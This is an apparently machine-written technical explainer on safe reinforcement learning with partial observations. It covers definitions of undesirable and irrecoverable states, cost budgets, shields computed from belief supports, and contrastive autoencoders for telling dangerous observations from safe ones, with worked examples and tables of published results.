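# Learning observation encoders that tell undesirable states from safe ones in partially observable reinforcement learning

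## What makes a state safe, undesirable or a violation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a computer game, a simulated robot or a real machine, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also avoid certain outcomes, both during and after training. Such an agent often has only a camera image or other sensor reading from which to judge whether its next action could do harm. One approach is to train an encoder, a function that turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that the lists for dangerous situations are far from those for harmless ones. Someone must first decide which situations count as dangerous, and an encoder trained on a poor definition will reproduce its mistakes.

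### Why exploration can do harm

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, which includes everything that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi$, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Many algorithms do this by estimating a value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Given the value function of the best possible policy, the agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

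The agent knows none of these values at the start, so it has to try actions to learn them. A common method, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that this method and others like it are unsafe simply because they contain a random component. Suppose one of three actions is disastrous and ε is 0.1. The agent then takes the disastrous action by chance on about one visit in thirty, and the probability that it has done so at least once after thirty visits is roughly 64%. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that algorithms without a model of the environment typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them.

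In many tasks the agent does not see the state. The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, build it from an ordinary Markov decision process by adding a set of possible observations and an observation function. This function, $O(o \mid a,s')$, gives the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. Nothing is hidden if every state produces its own distinct observation, but states that can look the same are aliased, and the agent may have to work out from its history how probable each of them is (its belief).

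### Three kinds of state

Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, start from a set of forbidden states, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$, which the designer of the system has to supply. Every state then falls into one of three classes:

- A state is a **safety violation** if it belongs to $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$.
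- A state outside that set is **undesirable** if at least one action $a$ gives $P(s' \mid s,a) > 0$ for some $s'$ in $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$. In an undesirable state, an action that can lead to the violation is an **unsafe action**.
- All remaining states are **safe**.

Separating undesirable states from safe ones is useful because the agent needs to be restrained only in undesirable states. A safe state contains no unsafe action, so a safety check has nothing to block there and the agent can explore freely.

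Doan and colleagues test their method in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, where the agent has to cross a field to a goal cell without stepping into lava. The agent can turn left, turn right, or move one cell forward, so the state includes the direction it faces as well as the cell it occupies. Suppose the agent is in a cell with lava to the east and free cells on the other sides. If it faces east, moving forward takes it into the lava, so the state is undesirable and "forward" is the unsafe action, while both turns are harmless. If it faces north, moving forward takes it to a free cell, and turning right only leaves it facing the lava. No single action can reach the lava, so the state is safe. The states in which it faces south or west are safe for the same reason.

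Labelling every state next to lava as undesirable would cause many false alarms by treating safe states as unsafe. Consider a seven-by-seven grid with lava down the middle column, except for one gap away from the edges. The agent can face four directions in each of the 43 free cells, which gives 172 states. If a state is undesirable only when the agent faces lava, 14 states are undesirable. Twelve are beside the six lava cells, one on either side of each, and two are in the gap, which has lava above and below. Thirteen cells touch the lava, so the cruder rule would flag 52 states, 38 of them falsely. The encoder has a harder task under the finer rule, though, because two images that differ only in the agent's direction can have opposite labels.

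Doan and colleagues pose their problem as a POMDP, but their formal statement includes a set of observations and no observation function, so it does not specify how much is hidden from the agent. In their experiments the agent receives an image of the whole grid, and nothing appears to be hidden. The three-way definition applies to states, so an observation has a definite label only if every state that could have produced it has the same label.

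Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) draw nearly the same line in *SAFEADAPT*, although their problem is how to retrain an agent for a new task without making it less safe on the old one. Their labelling function $U(s,a)$ is 1 when action $a$, taken in state $s$, could put the agent in an unsafe state one step later. In all other cases it is 0. A state is "safety-critical" if at least one available action has $U = 1$. Outside the forbidden set, the safety-critical states are exactly the undesirable states of Doan and colleagues. The label depends on which actions are available. In Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, every cell beside a hole in the ice is safety-critical, unlike in the lava grid, because the agent can move up, down, left or right and has no facing direction.

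Both definitions depend on whether harm is possible, however improbable. Anisimov and colleagues call theirs conservative for that reason. In the lava grid, actions have their intended effects, so this strictness has no downside. But if turning made the agent slide forward once in a million attempts, turning in front of lava would also count as unsafe, and an agent facing lava would have no safe action.

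### Where one step is too short

A one-step definition can label a state safe even when a crash is already unavoidable. Suppose a car moves a whole number of cells per step, and just before each move the driver can raise the speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it. The car is at speed 5 and there is a wall 7 cells ahead. On the next step it covers 4, 5 or 6 cells, so no action hits the wall, and the state is safe under the definition of Doan and colleagues. But even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car covers 4 cells and then 3, and hits the wall on the second step.

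Thomas and colleagues, whose definitions Doan and colleagues adapted, call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it ends in one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. Fourteen years earlier, Hans and colleagues had made the same distinction, calling a state "supercritical" if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. They called a state "critical" if the agent can still avoid fatal transitions from it, but at least one action would be fatal or could lead to a supercritical state.

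Doan and colleagues adapted the scheme by replacing the condition "every sequence of actions fails" with "some action fails at once". A state can meet both conditions, or either one without the other. To apply the labels of Hans and colleagues here, we treat a crash or a step into lava as a fatal transition.

| Situation | Doan and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues | Hans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
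| Agent facing lava, free to turn | undesirable | safe | critical |
| Car at speed 5, wall 11 cells ahead | safe | safe | critical |
| Car at speed 5, wall 7 cells ahead | safe | irrecoverable | supercritical |
| Car at speed 4, wall 3 cells ahead | undesirable | irrecoverable | supercritical |

The label in the last column is the useful one for a safety check. At speed 5 the car needs 10 cells to stop, so with the wall 11 cells ahead it can avoid a crash only by braking now. At any distance from 11 to 21 cells, accelerating, and sometimes another of the three actions, would make a crash unavoidable. The one-step label changes from safe to undesirable at 6 cells, when the car can no longer stop in time.

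Hans and colleagues describe a simplified gas turbine in which the current reward also fails to show that a failure is coming. Burning more fuel yields more power but causes humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. Once the fuel level $f$ is above 0.5, the humming can grow by a factor of $2f$ per step, and the controller can change $f$ by only 0.05 at a time. Hans and colleagues count a transition as fatal if its reward is below −1. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 2, their equations give a reward of about 3.1, which is close to the best attainable. Yet even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the reward falls below −1 on the fourth step.

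The one-step definition suffices if every safety-critical state has at least one safe action, which *SAFEADAPT* assumes. An agent outside the forbidden set can then always take another step without a violation, so no state is irrecoverable. The lava grid meets this condition because the agent can always turn, but a vehicle with momentum does not. Good results with a one-step label in MiniGrid may therefore be weak evidence of how the same method would perform on a robot.

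A label that depends on several future steps requires more information than a one-step label. One recorded step into lava proves that the state before it was undesirable, but a single recorded crash does not prove that an earlier state was irrecoverable, because a different sequence of actions might have avoided the crash. To tell whether a state was irrecoverable, we need to know what the untried actions would have done, and there are broadly three ways to find out.

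The most exact method is to compute backwards from the violations, which requires a model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for a drone that must avoid buildings in wind. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which the wind can push the drone into the set whatever the drone does, repeating this until there are no more states to add. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and the model can be coarse, but it must include every way in which a violation can happen. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding computation for continuous systems such as aircraft or robot arms, where the amount of computation rises exponentially with the number of variables in the state. The result is a control-invariant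 set, meaning a set of states from each of which some permitted action keeps the system inside the set.

A less demanding way is to assume a horizon. Thomas and colleagues suppose that there is a number $H^*$ such that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps. For the car at speed 5, $H^*$ is 4. They then turn each violation into a trap that pays $-C$ on every later step, and prove that if

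$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards, every action that leads to a safe state has a higher value than every action that leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state. The penalty need not be large. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a horizon of 10 steps, anything above about 0.11 will do. The catch is that the agent has to compute these values, and for that it needs to know the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues learn a model from experience and look 10 steps ahead with it. Their proof covers a learned model only if its predictions always include the true next state, which nobody can check in advance.

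Finally, an agent can learn from outcomes under one fixed backup policy. Hans and colleagues record the lowest reward that follows when the turbine controller tries an action and then hands over to a cautious backup policy, and they fit a function to these records. This needs no model, but it tests only one way of recovering. With a weaker backup policy, learned from a short demonstration, the method classified actions as unsafe too early and explored a smaller area.

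### A cost budget or a shield

A definition of danger does not yet protect anyone, and researchers have two main ways of putting one to use during exploration.

One is to leave the agent free to choose and add a constraint to its objective. Besides the reward, each step now carries a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to maximise its return subject to

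$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is a budget that the designer sets. This is a constrained Markov decision process. The limit applies to an average. If a fall into lava ends the episode and $d$ is 0.1, a policy that falls in once in every ten episodes satisfies the constraint. It is also a condition on the policy that training should end with, and according to Fraunhofer's *Machine Learning*, methods of this type often take it for granted that the agent will enter unsafe states before it has learned a safe policy.

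The alternative is to step in between the agent and the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the shield to reinforcement learning. A shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. In the notation of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield $\nabla$ assigns to each state $s$ a set $\nabla(s)$ of allowed actions. If the policy's choice $\pi(s)$ is in that set, the agent carries it out; otherwise it carries out an action from the set, such as the one with the highest $Q$ value. In the lava grid, when the agent faces lava, $\nabla(s)$ contains only the two turning actions; otherwise it contains all three actions.

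How well a shield works depends on how it defines a safe state. A shield that looks only one step ahead would allow the car any action at speed 5 with the wall 7 cells away, and one step later no safe action would remain. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by computing the shield in advance from a model, so that a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. If the model is correct, such a shield is safe and blocks no more actions than necessary.

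That combination is no longer possible once the designer accepts some risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the designer tolerates a total failure probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield has access only to the state the agent has reached, so it must either block the first policy or allow the second. A stricter shield, which rules out every action with any chance of later harm, may block most actions, as Heck and colleagues note.

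In practice, many shields use a learned safety critic instead of the computed set $\nabla(s)$. The critic is a function $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ that scores how safe an action is, and the agent replaces any action that scores below a threshold. Doan and colleagues use such a critic, but their agent consults it only when the current state appears undesirable. A learned critic gives no formal guarantee, and its protection depends on the quality of the training data. Some protection is still worth having when the agent sees only part of the state. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, which used shields computed from a model, the agent explored safely only when it had a shield.

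## Why is a single observation sometimes not enough?

An encoder whose only input is the current image cannot separate situations that look the same. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) describes a small maze where this matters. Five cells form a west-east corridor, and a two-cell passage leads south from each end and from the middle. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and a trap is at the bottom of each outer one. The agent senses only which neighbouring cells are free, so it receives the same observation in the upper cell of every passage, with free cells to the north and south and blocked cells to the east and west. Moving south from there leads to the goal in the middle passage and into a trap in the other two. By the definition of Doan and colleagues, two of these three aliased states are undesirable and one is safe.

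### What aliasing costs

Suppose an undesirable state and a safe state both produce the observation $o$. An encoder $f$ is a function, so it gives both states the same embedding, $f(o)$. Any check that uses only the embedding gives the same result for both. A larger network, more data or a different training loss makes no difference, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two states apart.

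If the agent is in an undesirable state on a share $p$ of its visits to this observation, a check that always answers "safe" is wrong on $p$ of the visits, and one that always answers "undesirable" is wrong on $1-p$. The best single answer is wrong on the smaller of these two shares. Randomising does not help, because a check that answers "undesirable" with probability $q$ is wrong on $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$ of the visits, which lies between $p$ and $1-p$. If the agent visits the three aliased cells of the maze equally often, $p$ is 2/3, and the best check is wrong on a third of the visits.

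Missed dangers and false alarms rarely matter equally. If $p$ is 0.1, returning "safe" is wrong on 10% of visits, but those are all the visits on which the agent is in danger. Suppose the designer considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The check should then return "undesirable" whenever $99p$ exceeds $1-p$, which happens when $p$ is above 0.01. Just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 warnings are false alarms, each of which restricts exploration unnecessarily.

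The share $p$ also changes as the agent learns. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a new policy changes how often the agent visits each state, but not the probability that a given state produces a given observation. If the agent learns to stay out of the outer passages, $p$ falls for the same image. A designer who set the check's threshold using data from an earlier policy may therefore have set it for the wrong $p$.

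An agent with memory can solve the maze easily. If it knows that it is in one of the outer passages but not which one, it can go north, see which corner of the corridor it has reached, walk to the middle and then go south twice. On the way down it receives the same observation as at the start, but it goes south instead of north because it remembers how it got there. Junges and colleagues note that no policy based only on the current observation can guarantee success from that starting point.

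### From a history to a belief

An agent that knows the environment's probabilities does not have to store its whole history. It can keep only its belief $b$, where $b(s)$ is the probability that the current state is $s$, and update it after every step. If the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s')\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid a,s'')\,\sum_s P(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

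The sum over $s$ in the numerator gives the probability that the action took the agent to $s'$, before accounting for the observation. The factor $O(o \mid a,s')$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Consider two corridors that look alike at the far end, one of which ends in lava. The agent is equally likely to be in either. On its way it may see a cue, such as a red glow on the wall, which appears with probability 0.8 in the lava corridor and 0.2 in the other. The agent does not change corridors, so the prediction step leaves the two probabilities as they are. If the agent sees the glow once, the probability of lava becomes

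$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80,$$

and if it sees a second, independent glow, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94.$$

At the far end, the image is equally likely in both corridors, so the factor $O$ cancels and the belief formed from the earlier cues does not change. The second calculation assumes that the cues are independent given the corridor. If the second glow is just the first one seen again, the probability should stay at 0.80.

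A check that uses only the final image is wrong half the time here. One chance to see the cue reduces the error rate to 20%. A second chance does not reduce the average error rate further. When the two observations agree, the agent is right 94% of the time, but they disagree in 32% of cases, which returns the belief to 0.5. A third chance reduces the error rate to about 10%.

### Acting on probability or on possibility

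There are two natural ways to turn a belief into a safety check. Let $\nabla(s)$ again be the set of actions that a shield would allow if it knew that the state was $s$. Scarbro and Mangal add up the probability of all the states in which an action is allowed, and let the agent take the action only if

$$\sum_{s:\,a \in \nabla(s)} b(s) \ge \beta,$$

where the designer chooses the threshold $\beta$. A stricter rule ignores the sizes of the probabilities. It looks only at the belief support, the set of states with non-zero probability, and forbids any action that is unsafe in even one of them.

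The two rules can behave very differently when the agent walks down its corridor and sees no glow. Each missing glow makes the harmless corridor four times as likely relative to the lava corridor. With $\beta = 0.95$, the probability rule blocks the final step forward after two missing glows, when the probability of safety is 0.94, and allows it after three, when it is 0.985. The support rule never allows the step, because the lava corridor remains possible even after ten missing glows, when its probability is about one in a million. Only an observation that can never occur in the lava corridor would remove it from the support.

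The support rule is more cautious, but it requires much less knowledge. The designer has to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are. If the list of possible transitions and observations is complete, every action the rule allows is safe. The probability rule requires the probabilities too, and guarantees only that each action it allows is safe with probability at least $\beta$, so the risk adds up over many steps. The limits that Heck and colleagues proved for shields that accept some risk also apply to the probability rule.

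In practice, the observation probabilities are estimates. Scarbro and Mangal study systems in which a neural network turns each camera image into one of a few symbols. They use labelled data to count how often each state leads to each symbol, then compute a confidence interval for each probability. Their shield allows an action only if it passes the threshold under every belief consistent with these intervals. In the corridor, suppose the interval for the probability of a glow is 0.7 to 0.9 before lava and 0.1 to 0.3 otherwise. After three observations without a glow, the worst-case probability of safety is 0.93, so the shield still blocks the step. It allows the step after four. The guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds with a confidence that the designer chooses, but it requires exact transition probabilities.

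Tracking every permitted belief takes a lot of computation, because the set's shape gets more complicated with each observation. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler set and update that set by solving a series of linear programs. They tested the method on four problems, including a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. It was most useful where a shield that relied on single estimates was too optimistic and a support-based shield was too coarse. The version with a proof did not scale to their largest models, but a sampling-based version that needs less computation and has no proof did.

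Support-based shields work especially poorly with neural networks. If a network can occasionally mistake any state for any other, every observation has a nonzero probability in every state, so observations never remove a state from the support. The support rule works best when sensors are limited but reliable, as in the maze.

### How a support-based shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines a support-based shield with deep reinforcement learning. The agent receives a partial model that lists the states, the possible transitions and the observations each state can produce, but not the transition probabilities or rewards. The designer also specifies which states to avoid and which are goals.

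Checking each state in the support separately is not enough. Suppose only "left" is safe in one of two aliased states and only "right" in the other. Each state has a safe action, but an agent that cannot tell them apart has none. The shield therefore has to keep the agent from getting into such a position, and it does so by treating whole supports as if they were states:

1. Before training, a program computes the winning region. A support belongs to it if there is one policy, based only on what the agent observes, that works for all of its states: whichever of them is the true one, that same policy never enters a state to avoid and reaches a goal state with probability 1.
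2. During training, a state estimator tracks the current support $B$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new support contains every state $s'$ that can follow from some $s$ in $B$ under $a$ and can produce $o$.
3. For each available action, the shield looks at all the supports that could result, one for each possible observation. It allows the action only if every one of them is in the winning region.
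4. The learning algorithm chooses among the allowed actions as usual.

The exact probabilities don't matter because a policy fails if it has any chance of reaching a trap, however small. Junges and colleagues prove that if one belief is winning, every belief with the same support is winning too.

Computing the winning region takes the most computation, because a model with $n$ states can have up to $2^n - 1$ supports. For 37 states that is about 137 billion, although only sets of states with the same observation need to be considered. To avoid listing them all, Junges and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for simple policies that choose each action from the current observation alone. Whenever the solver finds one that works, they add it to the problem as a shortcut that later policies can use. In the maze, the solver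 can find a simple policy that starts from either end of the corridor. A second policy can then go north out of an outer passage and take the shortcut. The search may miss some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but no less safe. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023), which applies such shields to an agent that plans ahead, stores only the winning region and checks each action when it comes up, so it doesn't need a stored list of allowed actions.

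The agent is guaranteed to avoid the forbidden states only if the partial model includes every transition that can really happen, though it may also include some that cannot. Guaranteeing that the agent also reaches the goal requires a model with exactly the right transitions, since a route that relies on an impossible one would be useless. The agent must also keep trying every allowed action, and even then there is no limit on how long it may take to reach the goal. The state estimator alone guarantees nothing, because it only identifies where the agent may be, without predicting what an action may lead to.

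### Effects on safety and reward

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated environments with between 37 and 5,976 states. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a grid with traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and fuel readings must not run out of energy. The agent must keep away from other robots in Avoid and Evade, catch one in Intercept, and find out which of two rocks is dangerous in Rocks. The table gives violations averaged over the six environments for REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, trained for 5,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues label these numbers "per episode", but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals.

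| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent committed a violation in 63% of training episodes. The zeros are expected from the proof when the partial model is correct, so they do not show how well the shield would work with an incorrect one. The last two rows are more informative because they cover runs in which the shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes. When it was then removed suddenly, the agent had never learned why some actions were missing. When the probability that the shield intervened was slowly reduced instead, the agent experienced a few of the penalties and learned to avoid most of the unsafe actions itself.

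Hiding part of the state made learning harder in experiments by Carr and colleagues. When the agent could see the complete state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six environments, even without a shield. With partial observations, it did not always find a good policy. In Avoid, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner out of the robots' reach and received an average reward of −100, although 991 was attainable.

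In Obstacle, aliased states led an unshielded agent into a trap. At one point the agent could be in either of two columns. A value function learned by DQN, another common algorithm, gave "south" the highest value of the four moves, 784, because it averaged over both columns and south was a good move in one of them. The agent went south and ended up in the trap. When the support contained only positions in the other column, the same function valued "south" at −456.

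Shielding usually improved the reward as well. In Obstacle, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the random agent could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so learning algorithms received the goal reward much more often. Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input also sped up learning, though by less. But in Obstacle, an unshielded agent that received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

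The benefit was small in Evade, where the shield seldom intervened and mostly blocked actions that would very rarely have led to a collision. In Refuel, the shield could reduce the reward. It sent the rover back to recharge whenever there was any chance of running out of energy, so the rover did not reach the goal in very short episodes, while an unshielded rover often reached it by taking the risk. The shield's disadvantage disappeared as episodes became longer.

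### Building a shield from parts

Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds in these environments, but the time rises steeply with size. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts and computes a shield for each. In Obstacle, the parts are the four quadrants of the grid. Each part also includes the states just outside it that the agent can reach in one step. In the local model, the agent stops at these states because the neighbouring part takes over from there. If a part does not contain the goal, the agent's local goal is to move to a neighbouring part that leads towards it.

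During training, each local shield receives the portion of the belief support that lies in its own part, and the agent may take an action only if all the local shields allow it. For example, if the agent could be in the top-left or the top-right quadrant, the shields for both quadrants must allow the action. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shield never lets the agent into a forbidden state if the parts together cover every state and each part includes the possible starting states that lie within it. Their theorem does not guarantee that the agent will reach the goal, or that the local shields will have an allowed action in common, even when each of them allows some action.

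The table compares computation times in seconds, with a limit of 100,000 seconds.

| Environment and grid width | States | Single shield | Combined shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | over limit | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | over limit | 860 |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
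| Evade, 10 | 16,391 | over limit | 1,609 |
| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | over limit | 4,601 |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of environment they can handle, but the improvement appears smaller from their state counts. The largest model with a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size with a combined shield has 49,235, about five times as many. The combined shield took 9,601 seconds on a still larger version of Evade, whose size is unknown because constructing the full model exceeded the time limit.

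The agents with combined shields committed no violations during or after training. During training, they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. After training, agents with either kind of shield reached it in 95% of runs, and unshielded agents in 40%. The violation counts for the unshielded agent, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the 2022 paper, even though that paper averaged over six environments and this one uses four. The counts were probably carried over, so they are not an independent confirmation. Combining shields also requires someone to choose the parts, which Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu did by hand. They suggest that an algorithm could instead cut the model where few transitions connect one region to another.

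### Why learn an encoder instead

All of these shields start from a finite list of states and the transitions between them. A designer can write this list for a grid world, but nobody has one for a robot that sees the world through a camera. Scarbro and Mangal reduce the images to a few symbols, but they still need to know the underlying states and the exact transition probabilities between those states. Carr and colleagues need to know only which transitions are possible, and they note that it is generally impossible to build a shield with the same hard guarantees from a weaker model than theirs.

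A learned encoder works without the list but lacks those guarantees. The state check of Doan and colleagues uses no transition model and learns from recorded observations, each labeled by whether the state turned out to be safe. But their encoder receives one observation at a time, so its error rate on aliased states cannot fall below the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Their experiments do not test this limit because nothing in them is hidden. To do better without a model, the encoder must take the history as input and learn from data what the belief update would calculate. That can work only if something in the history differed between the dangerous case and the harmless one. In the corridors, an agent whose camera cannot register the glow still has a belief of 0.5 when it reaches the end.

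## How is an encoder trained to hold undesirable and safe observations apart?

Doan and colleagues train their encoder to place embeddings of safe and unsafe observations far apart, and to keep enough information in each embedding to reconstruct the image it came from.

The network is an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder $f$, turns a single observation $o$, with no history, into an embedding $z = f(o)$ of 50 numbers. The encoder uses convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in the image. The second half, the decoder $g$, turns the embedding back into an image.

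All the training images come from one small MiniGrid environment. The Farama Foundation's *Crossing*, a page of MiniGrid's documentation, describes a room with streams of lava, each with a single safe crossing point. Stepping into the lava ends the episode. Doan and colleagues train on the S9N1 variant, which has one stream and measures nine by nine cells including the outer walls. Its interior is therefore a seven-by-seven field like the one in the earlier example, where 14 of 172 states were undesirable. MiniGrid's tool for full-view images draws each cell as 8 by 8 pixels by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus*. At that size, an image consists of 15,552 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 50.

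### A loss for pairs of observations

The loss that separates the classes takes observations two at a time. Let $D = \lVert f(o_i) - f(o_j) \rVert$ be the distance between two embeddings. The contrastive loss for the pair is

$$\ell(o_i,o_j) = \begin{cases} D^2 & \text{if the labels are the same,} \\ \max(0,\; m - D^2) & \text{if the labels differ,} \end{cases}$$

where the margin $m$ is 10. A pair from the same class costs more the further apart its embeddings are, so training pulls them together. A pair from different classes costs more the closer they are, so training pushes them apart. At distance 2, a same-class pair costs 4 and a different-class pair costs 6. The cost of a different-class pair reaches zero at a distance of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, because the margin applies to the squared distance. Beyond that point the loss has no further effect on the pair.

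Training on pairs in this way goes back to work on face recognition. In *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun (2005) trained a network to give similar outputs for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar outputs for photographs of different people. They explain that pulling matching pairs together is not enough, because a network that gives every image the same output brings all matching pairs to distance zero without distinguishing anyone. The loss therefore needs a second term that penalises closeness between images of different people.

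A year later, Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) introduced the margin in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. Their loss is $\tfrac12 D^2$ for similar pairs and $\tfrac12 \max(0, m - D)^2$ for dissimilar ones. They compare the second term to a spring that pushes two points apart until the distance between them is $m$, then stops pushing. Their margin applies to the distance itself, which changes where the push is strongest. The table compares the two versions, with the older margin set to 3.16 so that both pushes stop at the same distance. The strength of the push is the slope of the loss with respect to $D$.

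| Distance | Same-class cost, Doan | Different-class cost, Doan | Push, Doan | Push, Hadsell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss used by Hadsell and colleagues pushes two embeddings apart most strongly when they coincide, which is when separation matters most. In the version used by Doan and colleagues, the push is zero when the embeddings coincide and grows with distance until just before the margin. Chopra and colleagues had warned against squaring the distance because the slope nearly vanishes when two images from different classes have almost the same embedding, and training may then get stuck on what they call a "dangerous plateau".

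The lava grid contains many such pairs. Two images that differ only in the agent's direction are nearly identical, and an untrained network will usually give them similar embeddings. At a distance of 0.01, the squared version pushes them apart with a strength of 0.02, compared with 3.15 for the older version. The weak push need not stop training, since it grows once the embeddings begin to move apart and many optimisation methods enlarge small gradients. Doan and colleagues' plot of the S9N1 embeddings shows the two classes clearly separated, so their encoder evidently left the plateau in that environment.

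### What reconstruction adds and what it costs

The second loss compares the decoder's image with the original. In its usual form it is the squared difference over all pixels,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert o - g(f(o)) \rVert^2.$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{con}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + w_{\text{rec}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the average of $\ell$ over the pairs. The two weights that Doan and colleagues use are 100 and 0.01. They differ by a factor of 10,000, but this alone does not determine which loss dominates, because the size of the reconstruction loss depends on how the programmer measures it. Suppose the decoder gets one cell of the image completely wrong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the loss is an average, the mistake costs at most 0.012. If they run from 0 to 255 and the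 loss is a sum over the three colour channels, it can cost more than 12 million. Anyone who reuses the weights has to reuse these conventions too.

Without reconstruction, the encoder could discard almost everything about an observation except whether it is safe. The contrastive loss is zero if all safe observations share one embedding and all undesirable observations share another at least 3.16 away. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that training with a related loss often causes this, which is known as class collapse. In the seven-by-seven grid, 158 safe states would collapse to one point and 14 undesirable states to another. This would do little harm to a safety check there, because the unsafe action is always "forward". In Frozen Lake, the hole may be on any side of the agent, so a safety check could tell from a collapsed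 embedding that one of the moves is dangerous, but not which one.

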